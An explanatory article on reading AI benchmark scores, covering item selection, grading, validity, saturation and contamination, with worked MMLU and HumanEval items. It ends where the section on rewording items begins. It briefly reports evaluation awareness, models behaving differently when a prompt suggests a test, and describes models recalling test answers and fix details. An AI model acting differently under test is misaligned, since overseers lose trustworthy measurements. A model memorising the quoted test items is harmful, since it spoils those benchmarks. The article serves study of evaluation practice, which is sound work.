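# How to Interpret an AI Benchmark Score

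## What is an AI benchmark score?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking the answers, that different people run on AI systems to compare them. A benchmark score is the result of one run, usually the percentage of tasks the system got right. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, researchers cite them as evidence that a method works, and buyers and officials use them to judge what a system can do.

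*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, which a research community has adopted as its common basis for comparison. The metric is a rule that counts successes and failures and turns them into one number. Community adoption matters because if only one company runs a test, and only on its own model, there are no other scores to compare the result with.

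Benchmarking began as a way to compare computers before buying them. Raji and colleagues trace it to 1962, when a series of commercial reports began to compare machines by their performance on standard tasks. By 1976 the US government was using libraries of mock programs to test computers before it bought them. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, applied the idea to AI in the 1980s. After years of funding research that promised a great deal, it needed a way to find out whether anything had improved, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). It adopted the Common Task Framework, in which all competitors got the same training data for one narrow problem, such as speech recognition, and a referee scored each entry on data that no competitor had seen.

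### From a question to a mark

To build a benchmark, someone first chooses the questions or tasks. Each one is an *item*, and the whole set, in a stated version, is the *corpus*. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how students gathered 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects for the MMLU benchmark. They collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The researchers set aside a small number for worked examples and tuning, and kept 14,079 for the test.

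Every item needs a *reference answer* that the evaluator compares the output with. This can be a letter, a number, a suite of software tests, or a rubric (a written marking guide). Together, the reference answers form the *reference standard*. People write these answers and sometimes make mistakes, so a corpus can contain *faulty items*, where the reference answer is wrong or the wording or tests make fair marking impossible.

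One of the high-school mathematics questions in MMLU uses three made-up units. Four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the model has to work out how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The reference answer is C, since 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps.

Next the evaluator chooses which model to run and how to run it. A company can change the model behind a product name, so a careful evaluator specifies a *snapshot*, a fixed, dated version. The evaluator also sets how random the model's output is, how long it may reason before it answers, and whether it may use tools. Searching for the prompts, tools and settings that get the best performance from a model is called *elicitation*. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI evaluators),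 treats elicitation as an experiment in its own right and advises evaluators to use different items for it than for the published score.

The *harness*, the software that runs the test, now sends the item to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, with prompts that began by introducing multiple-choice questions about a subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the item, and the word "Answer:". In the prompt they print, two solved examples come before the daps question. One is about the length of the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100 (it is 76). The harness then compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and took the most probable letter, C, as the answer. C matches the reference answer, so the item gets a mark of 1 rather than 0. The procedure doesn't check how the model arrived at C, and a guess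 has one chance in four of getting the same mark.

The *grader* is whatever turns a model's output into a mark. Here it is a simple matching rule, and the multiple-choice format exists largely to make such a rule possible. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used evaluation harness, explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) why free text is much harder to grade. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Evaluators can restrict answers to a form that a machine can check, have another model grade them, or pay people to grade them, and each method introduces its own errors.

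### A coding task

Code avoids the wording problem because a computer can run it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) built HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming problems. Their model, Codex, had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share projects. That code already contained solutions to many published exercises, so they wrote the problems by hand. A model's exposure to a benchmark's items or answers, before or during the test, is called *contamination*.

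One of the easiest HumanEval items is to write a function named `incr_list`. The prompt gives the function's name and input, a one-line description (return the list with every element increased by 1) and two examples, one of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. Codex continues the text with a single line of code that adds 1 to each number. The harness cuts the output off if the model starts on another function, then runs the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a bad program can do no damage. It calls the function on various inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 such tests per problem, and an item counts as solved if the code passes all of its tests. The reference answer is therefore a set of tests, and any correct program will pass, even if it differs from the solution the item's author had in mind.

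A single try doesn't show whether Codex can solve this item. Chen and colleagues found that the largest Codex model had a 0.9 probability of passing, so about one run in ten would fail. Several measures therefore account for repeated tries. *pass@1* is the chance of success on one try, *pass@k* the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and *pass^k* the chance that all k do. If a model solves an item with probability p, and the tries are independent, these equal p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding on all three of three tries is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%. A reader therefore needs to know which measure was used.

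In practice p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and counted how many passed. From that count they calculated the fraction of all possible sets of k of those samples that contain at least one success, then averaged that fraction over the problems.

Most coding benchmarks today use larger tasks. In *SWE-bench* (2023), each item is a real bug report or request from a GitHub project, and the model has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The harness applies the patch to a frozen copy of the project, then runs tests that failed before the fix and tests that already passed. The item counts as solved only if all of these tests pass. The model usually needs a *scaffold* for this work, software that supplies tools and lets it take many steps, such as opening files, running code and trying again. Anthropic points out that such a test evaluates the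 scaffold and the model together.

An item has a *missing answer* if the run produced no usable answer for it, whatever the cause. The model may refuse or run out of time, the connection may drop, or the patch may be in a form that the harness can't apply. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official SWE-bench procedure as counting an attempt without a valid patch as a failure, just like a patch that fixes half the bug.

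### The average

The last step is to add up the marks and divide by the number of items. For MMLU, evaluators can average over all the questions or average the 57 subject scores. The two results differ because the subjects vary in size, and Biderman and colleagues report that the choice moves results by several percentage points.

On a hypothetical 200-item test, Model A gets 156 items right and 32 wrong, and its answers to the other 12 are missing. Its developer divides 156 by 200 and reports a score of 78%.

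### Three claims from one number

A reader who sees that 78% might come away believing any of the following:

- This configuration got 78% on these items.
- The model has this ability.
- The model will do well in use.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one above it, but people easily go from making the first claim to making the last, often within a sentence.

The claim about the configuration describes something that happened. To support it, the developer needs good records (the snapshot, prompts, settings, outputs and marks) and a reference standard without too many faulty items. Even this modest claim can be wrong, for instance if a bug in the harness threw away correct answers.

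The claim about ability generalizes beyond the 200 items, and statistics can support part of that generalization. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two quantities that a score might estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's expected performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, roughly its average over many reruns. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected performance on the wider population of items that the benchmark is assumed to sample. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate may be off by chance, can differ considerably between the two.

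Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are sufficient for generalizing from the score to the wider population. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, they must be drawn independently from the same population, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes sufficient, but they lead to wider error margins.

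But these conditions only support predictions about more items of the same kind. Suppose the 200 items are multiple-choice questions about tax law. If the conditions hold, model A should get roughly 78% on another 200 such questions. Whether that amounts to knowing tax law depends on *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the idea from psychology, where intelligence tests have the same problem, and write the general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that measurement plus assumptions implies inference. Here the measurement is the 78%. Most disputes about benchmarks are about the assumptions, which the people quoting the score seldom write down.

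Real use also differs from a test. A tax adviser's clients forget documents and ask the wrong question, and the adviser has no multiple-choice answers to pick from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the amount of computing power used in the test, and that real-world products often run with a different set-up. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. A model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. The International Network's guide treats it as a problem because the cues that trigger it are unlikely to occur in ordinary use. So the claim that model A will do well in a tax office needs evidence from tax offices, or from something much closer to them than an exam.

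### What people use scores for

Benchmark scores are most often used to compare how well models do the kind of task being tested. Comparing scores over time shows progress, but a single benchmark is rarely useful long enough to show it over a long period. Eventually it reaches *saturation*, when the leading models score so close together, usually near the top, that the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which works only where enough models have taken several of the tests.

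Scores also help developers judge whether a system is ready for release. Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tasks that a system already passes nearly every time, so that a drop in the score shows that an update broke something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that sound evaluation practice can also inform procurement. It recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but warns that they can't meet every evaluation objective.

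Governments have started to supply their own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a NIST programme that grades models on exclusive data. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US agencies determine the risk a model poses in chemistry. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that the results of model evaluations are reproducible and hold outside the test.

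Because so much depends on benchmark scores, developers have a strong incentive to make theirs look good, and Biderman and colleagues say that evaluations are also advertisements. Shared tests are still worth keeping, mostly because having none is worse. Raji and colleagues recount that before a common database for face recognition appeared in the 1990s, few developers reported results on the same images, so nobody could make an informed comparison between their systems.

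There is also some evidence that a flawed test can still rank models correctly. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly every standard criticism of benchmarks, but notes that rankings in image recognition stayed largely the same across datasets, even though accuracy changed between similar ones. The ranking held even on a dataset of noisy web images that researchers had made as unlike the original as they could. Hardt doesn't think readers can count on the same stability in rankings of today's language models. These models have trained on unknown portions of the web, and many of their rankings combine scores from many different tasks, so adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

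## Do the test questions represent the ability in the benchmark's name?

A benchmark's name usually refers to a broad ability, such as language understanding or software engineering, but its questions come from a much narrower source, often whatever material its makers could get. The score only describes performance on those questions, so a reader who wants to know about the ability has to find out how the makers chose the questions.

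### Where the items come from

Many benchmarks use human exams because the questions and answers already exist, but examiners write them to test people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that American students take without a calculator. Its numbers are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is poor evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Exams also over-represent knowledge that professions want to certify. Taiwan has national exams in pharmacology and railway engineering, but none on everyday knowledge such as whether passengers may drink water on the metro.

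SWE-bench takes real work from code repositories, but it grades patches by running tests, so it can only include bugs that a programmer has already fixed, in public projects with good tests. It leaves out requests that a company's programmers discuss at length and then abandon.

Experts can also write items from scratch, as Chen and colleagues did for HumanEval. These items reflect the experts' idea of a good test question, which tends to be short and self-contained, with one right answer. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that handwritten items were the most common kind. About 41% used at least some invented tasks, such as reading a fictional conversation and working out what each participant believes. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

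Web text covers only what people have written down. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests everyday knowledge about Taiwan with questions that a language model drafted from Taiwan.md, a community-run collection of 924 articles. Drafting questions this way leaves patterns in them. The model put the correct answer in option A 84% of the time, so anyone who always picked A would have scored 84%. Huang and colleagues shuffled the options, which reduced that score to 24.9%, about the same as guessing. Telling the model to write questions that didn't depend on the source articles didn't help, as the share of such questions fell from 40% to 32%.

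Some evaluators use requests from real users. On sites called arenas, people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. In Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, Clémentine Fourrier, who worked on a leaderboard of open models at the AI company Hugging Face, calls arenas "sociological experiments". The votes provide plenty of evidence about what users like but not always much about what models can do, because people tend to prefer replies that match their own views and sometimes choose a persuasive wrong answer over a correct one.

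Only a third of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues relied on a single source for their questions, and 43% reused items from earlier benchmarks and so could inherit those benchmarks' faults.

### From 629,343 exam questions to one score

The larger part of OpenTWBench is an exam benchmark, and Huang and colleagues recorded nearly every decision that went into it. They started with 13,812 papers from fifteen years of Taiwan's national exams, which the government publishes with official answers. They rejected about one paper in six, mostly because their software couldn't read the whole paper. The remaining papers contained 629,343 questions, and about 41% of them ended up in the benchmark.

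| Step | Items |
| --- | --- |
| Questions extracted from the papers | 629,343 |
| Reprints of a question from an earlier year | −265,736 |
| Questions in English | −70,386 |
| Questions without exactly four options | −14,779 |
| Questions that refer to a figure | −6,113 |
| Questions that the examiners had voided | −5,430 |
| Other reasons | −11,045 |
| Published corpus | 255,854 |
| Withdrawn after a second check | −2,180 |
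| Items that count towards scores | 253,674 |

Duplicates were by far the largest group. Taiwan's examiners reuse questions across years and professions, and a question left in the corpus five times would count five times in the average. Questions with identical wording aren't always duplicates, though. One question about ventilators appears six times between 2014 and 2019 with different options each time, so it counts as six questions. Huang and colleagues therefore compared each question together with its options, regardless of the order of the options.

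Filters also delete good questions. Two early versions of the filter for English questions removed 18,634 valid medical questions because their answer options contained English terms. Questions about a missing figure also had to be filtered out, since a model that receives only text can't answer them. But the Chinese character for "figure" also appears in the word for "books", so a filter that searched for that character alone would have deleted questions about how libraries classify books. Huang and colleagues instead searched for phrases that point to a figure, and believed this solved the problem.

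When they checked the subjects with low scores, they found questions about a muscle marked with an asterisk and about what an ultrasound showed, but the images were missing. They then went through all 148 subjects again and withdrew 2,180 more items. About 86% of these referred to a missing figure, and most of the others needed a missing table, passage or earlier question.

The effect on the overall average is small. Even if a model had got all 2,180 removed items wrong, including them would only lower a score of 82.2% to about 81.5%. But 277 of the items were in dentistry, 166 in electronics and 142 in diagnostic radiology, and in those subjects errors caused by missing pictures could easily be mistaken for a model's lack of knowledge. Huang and colleagues also point out that it's easy to list what a filter deleted and check for mistakes, but somebody has to read the corpus to find the bad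 items it missed. They expect any corpus assembled this way to need a second pass.

The next choice was how much each subject should count. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on all 253,674 items, and it scored 82.19%. Doing this for a leaderboard of more than 100 models would have cost too much, so the other models answered a sample of at most 150 items per subject. The big subjects dominate the average in the full corpus, while nearly every subject has the same weight in the sample. When Huang and colleagues recalculated Qwen's average with the sample's weights, it fell by 2.04 points, to about 80.1%, although its answers were the same. The average fell because Qwen does better in the big subjects, many of which are medical. It averaged 85.5% in subjects with at least 2,000 items and 77.4% in those with fewer than 500.

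A two-point difference can change a comparison. With the same weighting, Qwen is two points behind Google's gemma-4-31B, which scored 82.1% on the sample. The two look tied if you compare gemma's sample score with Qwen's full-corpus score. I don't think either weighting is right in general. Weighting by question reflects how many questions Taiwan's examiners happened to write in each subject, and weighting subjects equally gives maritime navigation the same importance as medicine.

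Both averages combine very different subject scores. Qwen got 97–98% in clinical medicine and 43–50% in a group of law subjects that includes tax law and civil procedure. The harness could not read an answer in at least a quarter of the model's responses in those law subjects, so these scores may understate its ability in law. A hospital relying on the 82% average would underestimate the model, and a law firm would badly overestimate it. Huang and colleagues publish all 148 subject scores for this reason.

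### Keeping only the items that models fail

Benchmark makers often remove easy items, because an item that every model gets right doesn't help to tell models apart. Huang and colleagues did this with their test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan. They gave 2,665 questions to seven models and dropped the 969 that all seven answered correctly, which left 1,696. Qwen3.8-27B, which wasn't used in the selection, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the harder one, so it got about 95% of the dropped questions right. Because the makers chose the difficulty, the 59% can't mean that Qwen knows 59% of everyday facts about Taiwan.

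Selecting items this way might be unfair to the models that took part, because their own mistakes decided which items stayed. To check, Huang and colleagues repeated the selection with one model left out, then tested that model on the selected items. Mid-ranked models scored within about 3 points of the others' average, the two strongest scored higher, and the ranking stayed the same. Overall, the selection changed the models' percentages a lot but hardly affected their order.

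The percentages also went out of date quickly. Huang and colleagues had aimed for scores around a pass mark, and when they fixed the set of seven models on August 24, 2026, those models scored from 46.9% to 74.6%. The leading models stayed in that range for about six weeks. By October 14 the leaderboard had 108 models, of which 22 scored above the range, and the best scored 91.6%. The test still separated models well enough to be useful for comparisons, but 75% was no longer the excellent score it had been in August.

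### What makes a test valid

All these choices affect construct validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Bean, Hafner and colleagues illustrate this in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* with LinkedIn's puzzle games, where messages tell players that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. Even if LinkedIn times a sudoku perfectly, the time is very little evidence of who is smarter.

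Researchers look for several kinds of evidence, including *content validity*, which means that a test's items cover all the important parts of the ability. Taiwan's exams, for example, don't cover everyday life, and this matters for some models. On the exam sample, a small model tuned on Taiwanese material scored 20 points below Llama-3.3-70B, a general model about 17 times its size. On everyday questions the two were less than a point apart, so someone who saw only the exam scores would have missed the small model's strength in that area.

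A benchmark has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) explains why this isn't enough, using two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores agree just as closely with scores on a geography quiz, their agreement with FrontierMath scores isn't evidence that MATH measures anything specifically mathematical. A benchmark also needs *discriminant validity*, which means that its scores agree less with those from tests of different abilities.

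A score has *predictive validity* if it can be used to predict how the model will perform later or elsewhere, such as at work. Buyers usually care about this most. In the review of 445 benchmarks, 31% of the papers compared their test with a more realistic setting.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

For that review, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which gave 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, an expert answered a set of questions about the ability, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims.

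Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Many of the abilities also combined several skills. A test of "agentic capabilities" might require a model to recognise what the user wants and to write its output in a strict format, and a single score can't show which of these the model failed to do.

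Item selection was often weak too. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is readily available, supplied all the items in 12.3% of benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% included any randomly drawn items. Generalized accuracy treats the corpus as a sample from a wider population of items, and without a random draw, the usual formulas for its margin of error rest on an unchecked assumption. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and about half (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

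These percentages are rough. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, and agreement between the two reviews was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. A benchmark can be valid even if its developers never argued that it was, so the review is better evidence of how researchers justify their tests than of how many tests are bad.

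Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the ability.
- Measure that ability and nothing else.
- Choose items that represent the whole task.
- Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Compare models with statistical methods.
- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the claim that the test is valid.

The advice to measure nothing else is hard to follow. Benchmarks often require answers in JSON, a strict data format, so a model that is bad at writing JSON can look incapable of many other tasks. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately, so that evaluators can tell formatting errors from a lack of the ability being tested.

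Bean and colleagues also apply the list to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K paper defines the task clearly, uses problems written from scratch and reports results from several runs of the models. However, the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and the paper doesn't analyse the errors. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but that people should be more careful when they use it as evidence of "logical reasoning".

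### When the leading models all score the same

A valid test can still become useless for comparing models. For some years, researchers tested new methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that current methods score about 99.87% on it and that researchers consider it essentially solved.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then calculated a saturation index, exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows larger than chance would explain. They counted benchmarks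 with an index of 0.7 or above as highly saturated, and 29 of the 60 reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how many items each test is assumed to have. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items, to stop benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items from dominating the results. Suppose that the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-item test and the fifth-best scores 90%. Using 100 items, the square root of 10,000, gives a standard error of about 4 points for the gap, an R of about 0.5, and an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Using all 10,000 gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, an R of nearly 5, and an index of practically zero.

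When Akhtar and colleagues tested this by switching to the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, but their order from least to most saturated remained similar (a rank correlation of 0.92). The order is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its size. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but age still predicted saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more items. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar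 age. Those with open-ended questions were no less saturated than those with multiple-choice questions.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping test items private, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

If the test is valid and the top models all score near 100%, saturation may mean that they have mastered the task. If they are bunched together at 40%, they clearly haven't, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Akhtar and colleagues call this second case stagnation, but their index only measures the gap between models, so readers have to look at the scores themselves to tell the two cases apart.

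One suggestion is to keep adding new and harder items. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof by Moritz Hardt's group that progress on such dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also argued in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) that a widely used benchmark is hard to abandon because people want to compare each new model with previous ones.

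### Do all benchmarks measure the same thing?

Benchmarks with very different names often rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI, a research group, compared more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories. This is poor discriminant validity, since a coding test should agree with other coding tests much more than with a mathematics test.

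Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two the same way. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common.

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many abilities explain a set of benchmark scores. The basic equation is x = Lf + e, where x is an AI model's list of benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities (the factors), L contains the weight of each ability in each benchmark, and e is measurement error. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. Either every benchmark measures a separate ability, unrelated to the others, or one general ability explains everything the scores have in common. Scores on different benchmarks are correlated, which rules out the first extreme.

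Several studies suggest that different benchmarks largely measure a single ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounted for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models. However, the same study found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That figure may be based on as few as five models.

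Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so an analysis that looks for a common cause will tend to find size, which isn't an ability. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns then built a statistical model that separates ability from size and measurement error. It allows for size to affect the abilities, and it assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Instead of one dominant factor, this model produced three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the variation. They roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of things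 over many steps.

However, Kearns also ran a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size, and the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the curve broke up the general factor and that including size had little effect. Size does explain some of the agreement between tasks. When Kearns removed its effect, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks still had a good deal in common. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an earlier method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The number of abilities that researchers find therefore depends a lot on how they set up the analysis, and the dispute remains open.

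Even two highly correlated tests can differ in ways that matter to particular users, such as someone choosing a model for Taiwanese customers. The two OpenTWBench tests rank 107 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, or 0.89 among the top twenty. But when Huang and colleagues marked both tests by the same lenient rule, the seven models tuned for Taiwan ranked an average of 15.6 places higher on everyday knowledge than on the exams.

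### Can any benchmark be general?

Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no dataset can represent an ability as broad as language understanding or visual understanding, because any dataset is finite and specific to a context. The title of their paper alludes to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside. They were criticizing the way researchers treated "general" benchmarks such as GLUE, for language, and ImageNet, for images, as measures of the whole ability. They don't deny that such benchmarks are useful, and object mainly to the claims that people attach to them.

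The correlations partly answer this objection, because a finite set of questions provides some information about how models will rank on other sets. But the percentage score doesn't carry over in the same way, and people usually quote the percentage.

Hardt makes a similar distinction in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He considers model rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks, because rankings in image recognition proved so stable. On this view, a benchmark can be good evidence that one model is better than another at a task, even if the 82% means little outside the test.

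Hardt trusts the rankings of language models less, and proposes training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test, so that none wins through better preparation. That would be difficult for outsiders when a company keeps its model's weights private. It also wouldn't remove the instability that comes from combining many tasks. Hardt compares a benchmark with many tasks to an election in which each task's ranking of the models counts as a vote, so results from voting theory apply. The more varied the tasks are, the more easily an irrelevant change can alter the overall ranking, so a benchmark with very broad coverage loses some of the stability that made rankings useful.

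## Has the model already seen the questions or answers?

Even a well-chosen set of questions stops measuring an ability if the model already has the answers. This contamination can happen in several ways, which affect the score differently.

In the simplest case, whole benchmark items end up in the training data, because companies train models on huge amounts of web text and many benchmarks are on the web with their answers. A model that has memorised an item may still fail a similar one, so memorising raises its score only on the copied items.

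Paraphrased solutions also reach the training data through blog posts, forum threads and translations. Companies can filter out exact copies of a test, but not everything people have written about it. This material may contain the full answer or only a hint, so it helps the model more on some questions than on others.

A developer can also train a model on thousands of tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's. The model gets better at such tasks, including new ones, so the score misleads only readers who take it as a measure of something broader. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, call this kind of skill exam-oriented competence. They accept that it has practical value, since real uses often involve standard prompts and formats too.

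A model with tools can find the answer during the test by searching the web or a project's history. The resulting gain in score depends on what the harness lets the model access, and it disappears when the evaluator blocks access to the answer.

A question the model has already seen raises its score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the questions unaided and recalls the answers to a random share c. Its score rises by c(1 − p). If c is 20%, a model that would have scored 50% gains 10 points, while one that would have scored 90% gains only 2. Evidence that a model has seen a test doesn't show that it recalled any particular answer, or how many points to subtract.

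### Searching for copies

The most direct check is to search the training data for the benchmark questions. Companies usually keep that data private, so outsiders search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, entered the start of 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject, into a search engine. They flagged a question as contaminated if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions.

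The method misses paraphrases, and a search engine may find pages that a model didn't train on. MMLU's questions also came from free websites, so some were bound to turn up. The most striking figure, 66.7% contamination in philosophy, comes from six out of nine questions. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to reported accuracy, but they didn't measure this effect; they multiplied the accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4.

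### Asking the model to fill the gaps

Another approach is to show the model part of an item and ask for the rest. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of their 513 questions, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. Someone who has never seen a question can rarely reproduce the exact wording of a wrong option. The six models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time on average.

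Their headline figure of 72.5% is much higher but much weaker evidence. It counts any reply that shares at least half its words with the missing option, and any case where the model restored a word deleted from the question. Models can often do both by ordinary guessing. If two of the options are "increases" and "stays the same", a third is probably "decreases". For the deleted words, Reddy M and Karmakar compare the models with someone picking at random from the whole vocabulary, who would be right about 0.002% of the time. A fairer comparison would be the models' results on the same exercise with questions written after their training.

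OpenAI used a more thorough version on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked for the company in 2024. Developers routinely reported scores on it when they released models. OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination, as its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

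OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the remark that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1, and Django's release notes confirm that it was.

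To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, original fix and tests, and 15 turns to try different approaches. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the questioned model had revealed. OpenAI also checked the cases that looked worst to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away itself.

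All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 received a short piece of the description and produced the exact condition that programmers had added to fix a login bug. Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in another project and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini received only a task's identification number and reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

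These examples show that the models had seen some of the items or fixes. OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks affected, and a model that can't recite a fix may still have learned something from it. I think the 31 near-impossible tasks are better evidence that exposure raised the score, because passing their tests required details the tasks didn't include.

### Rewording the items

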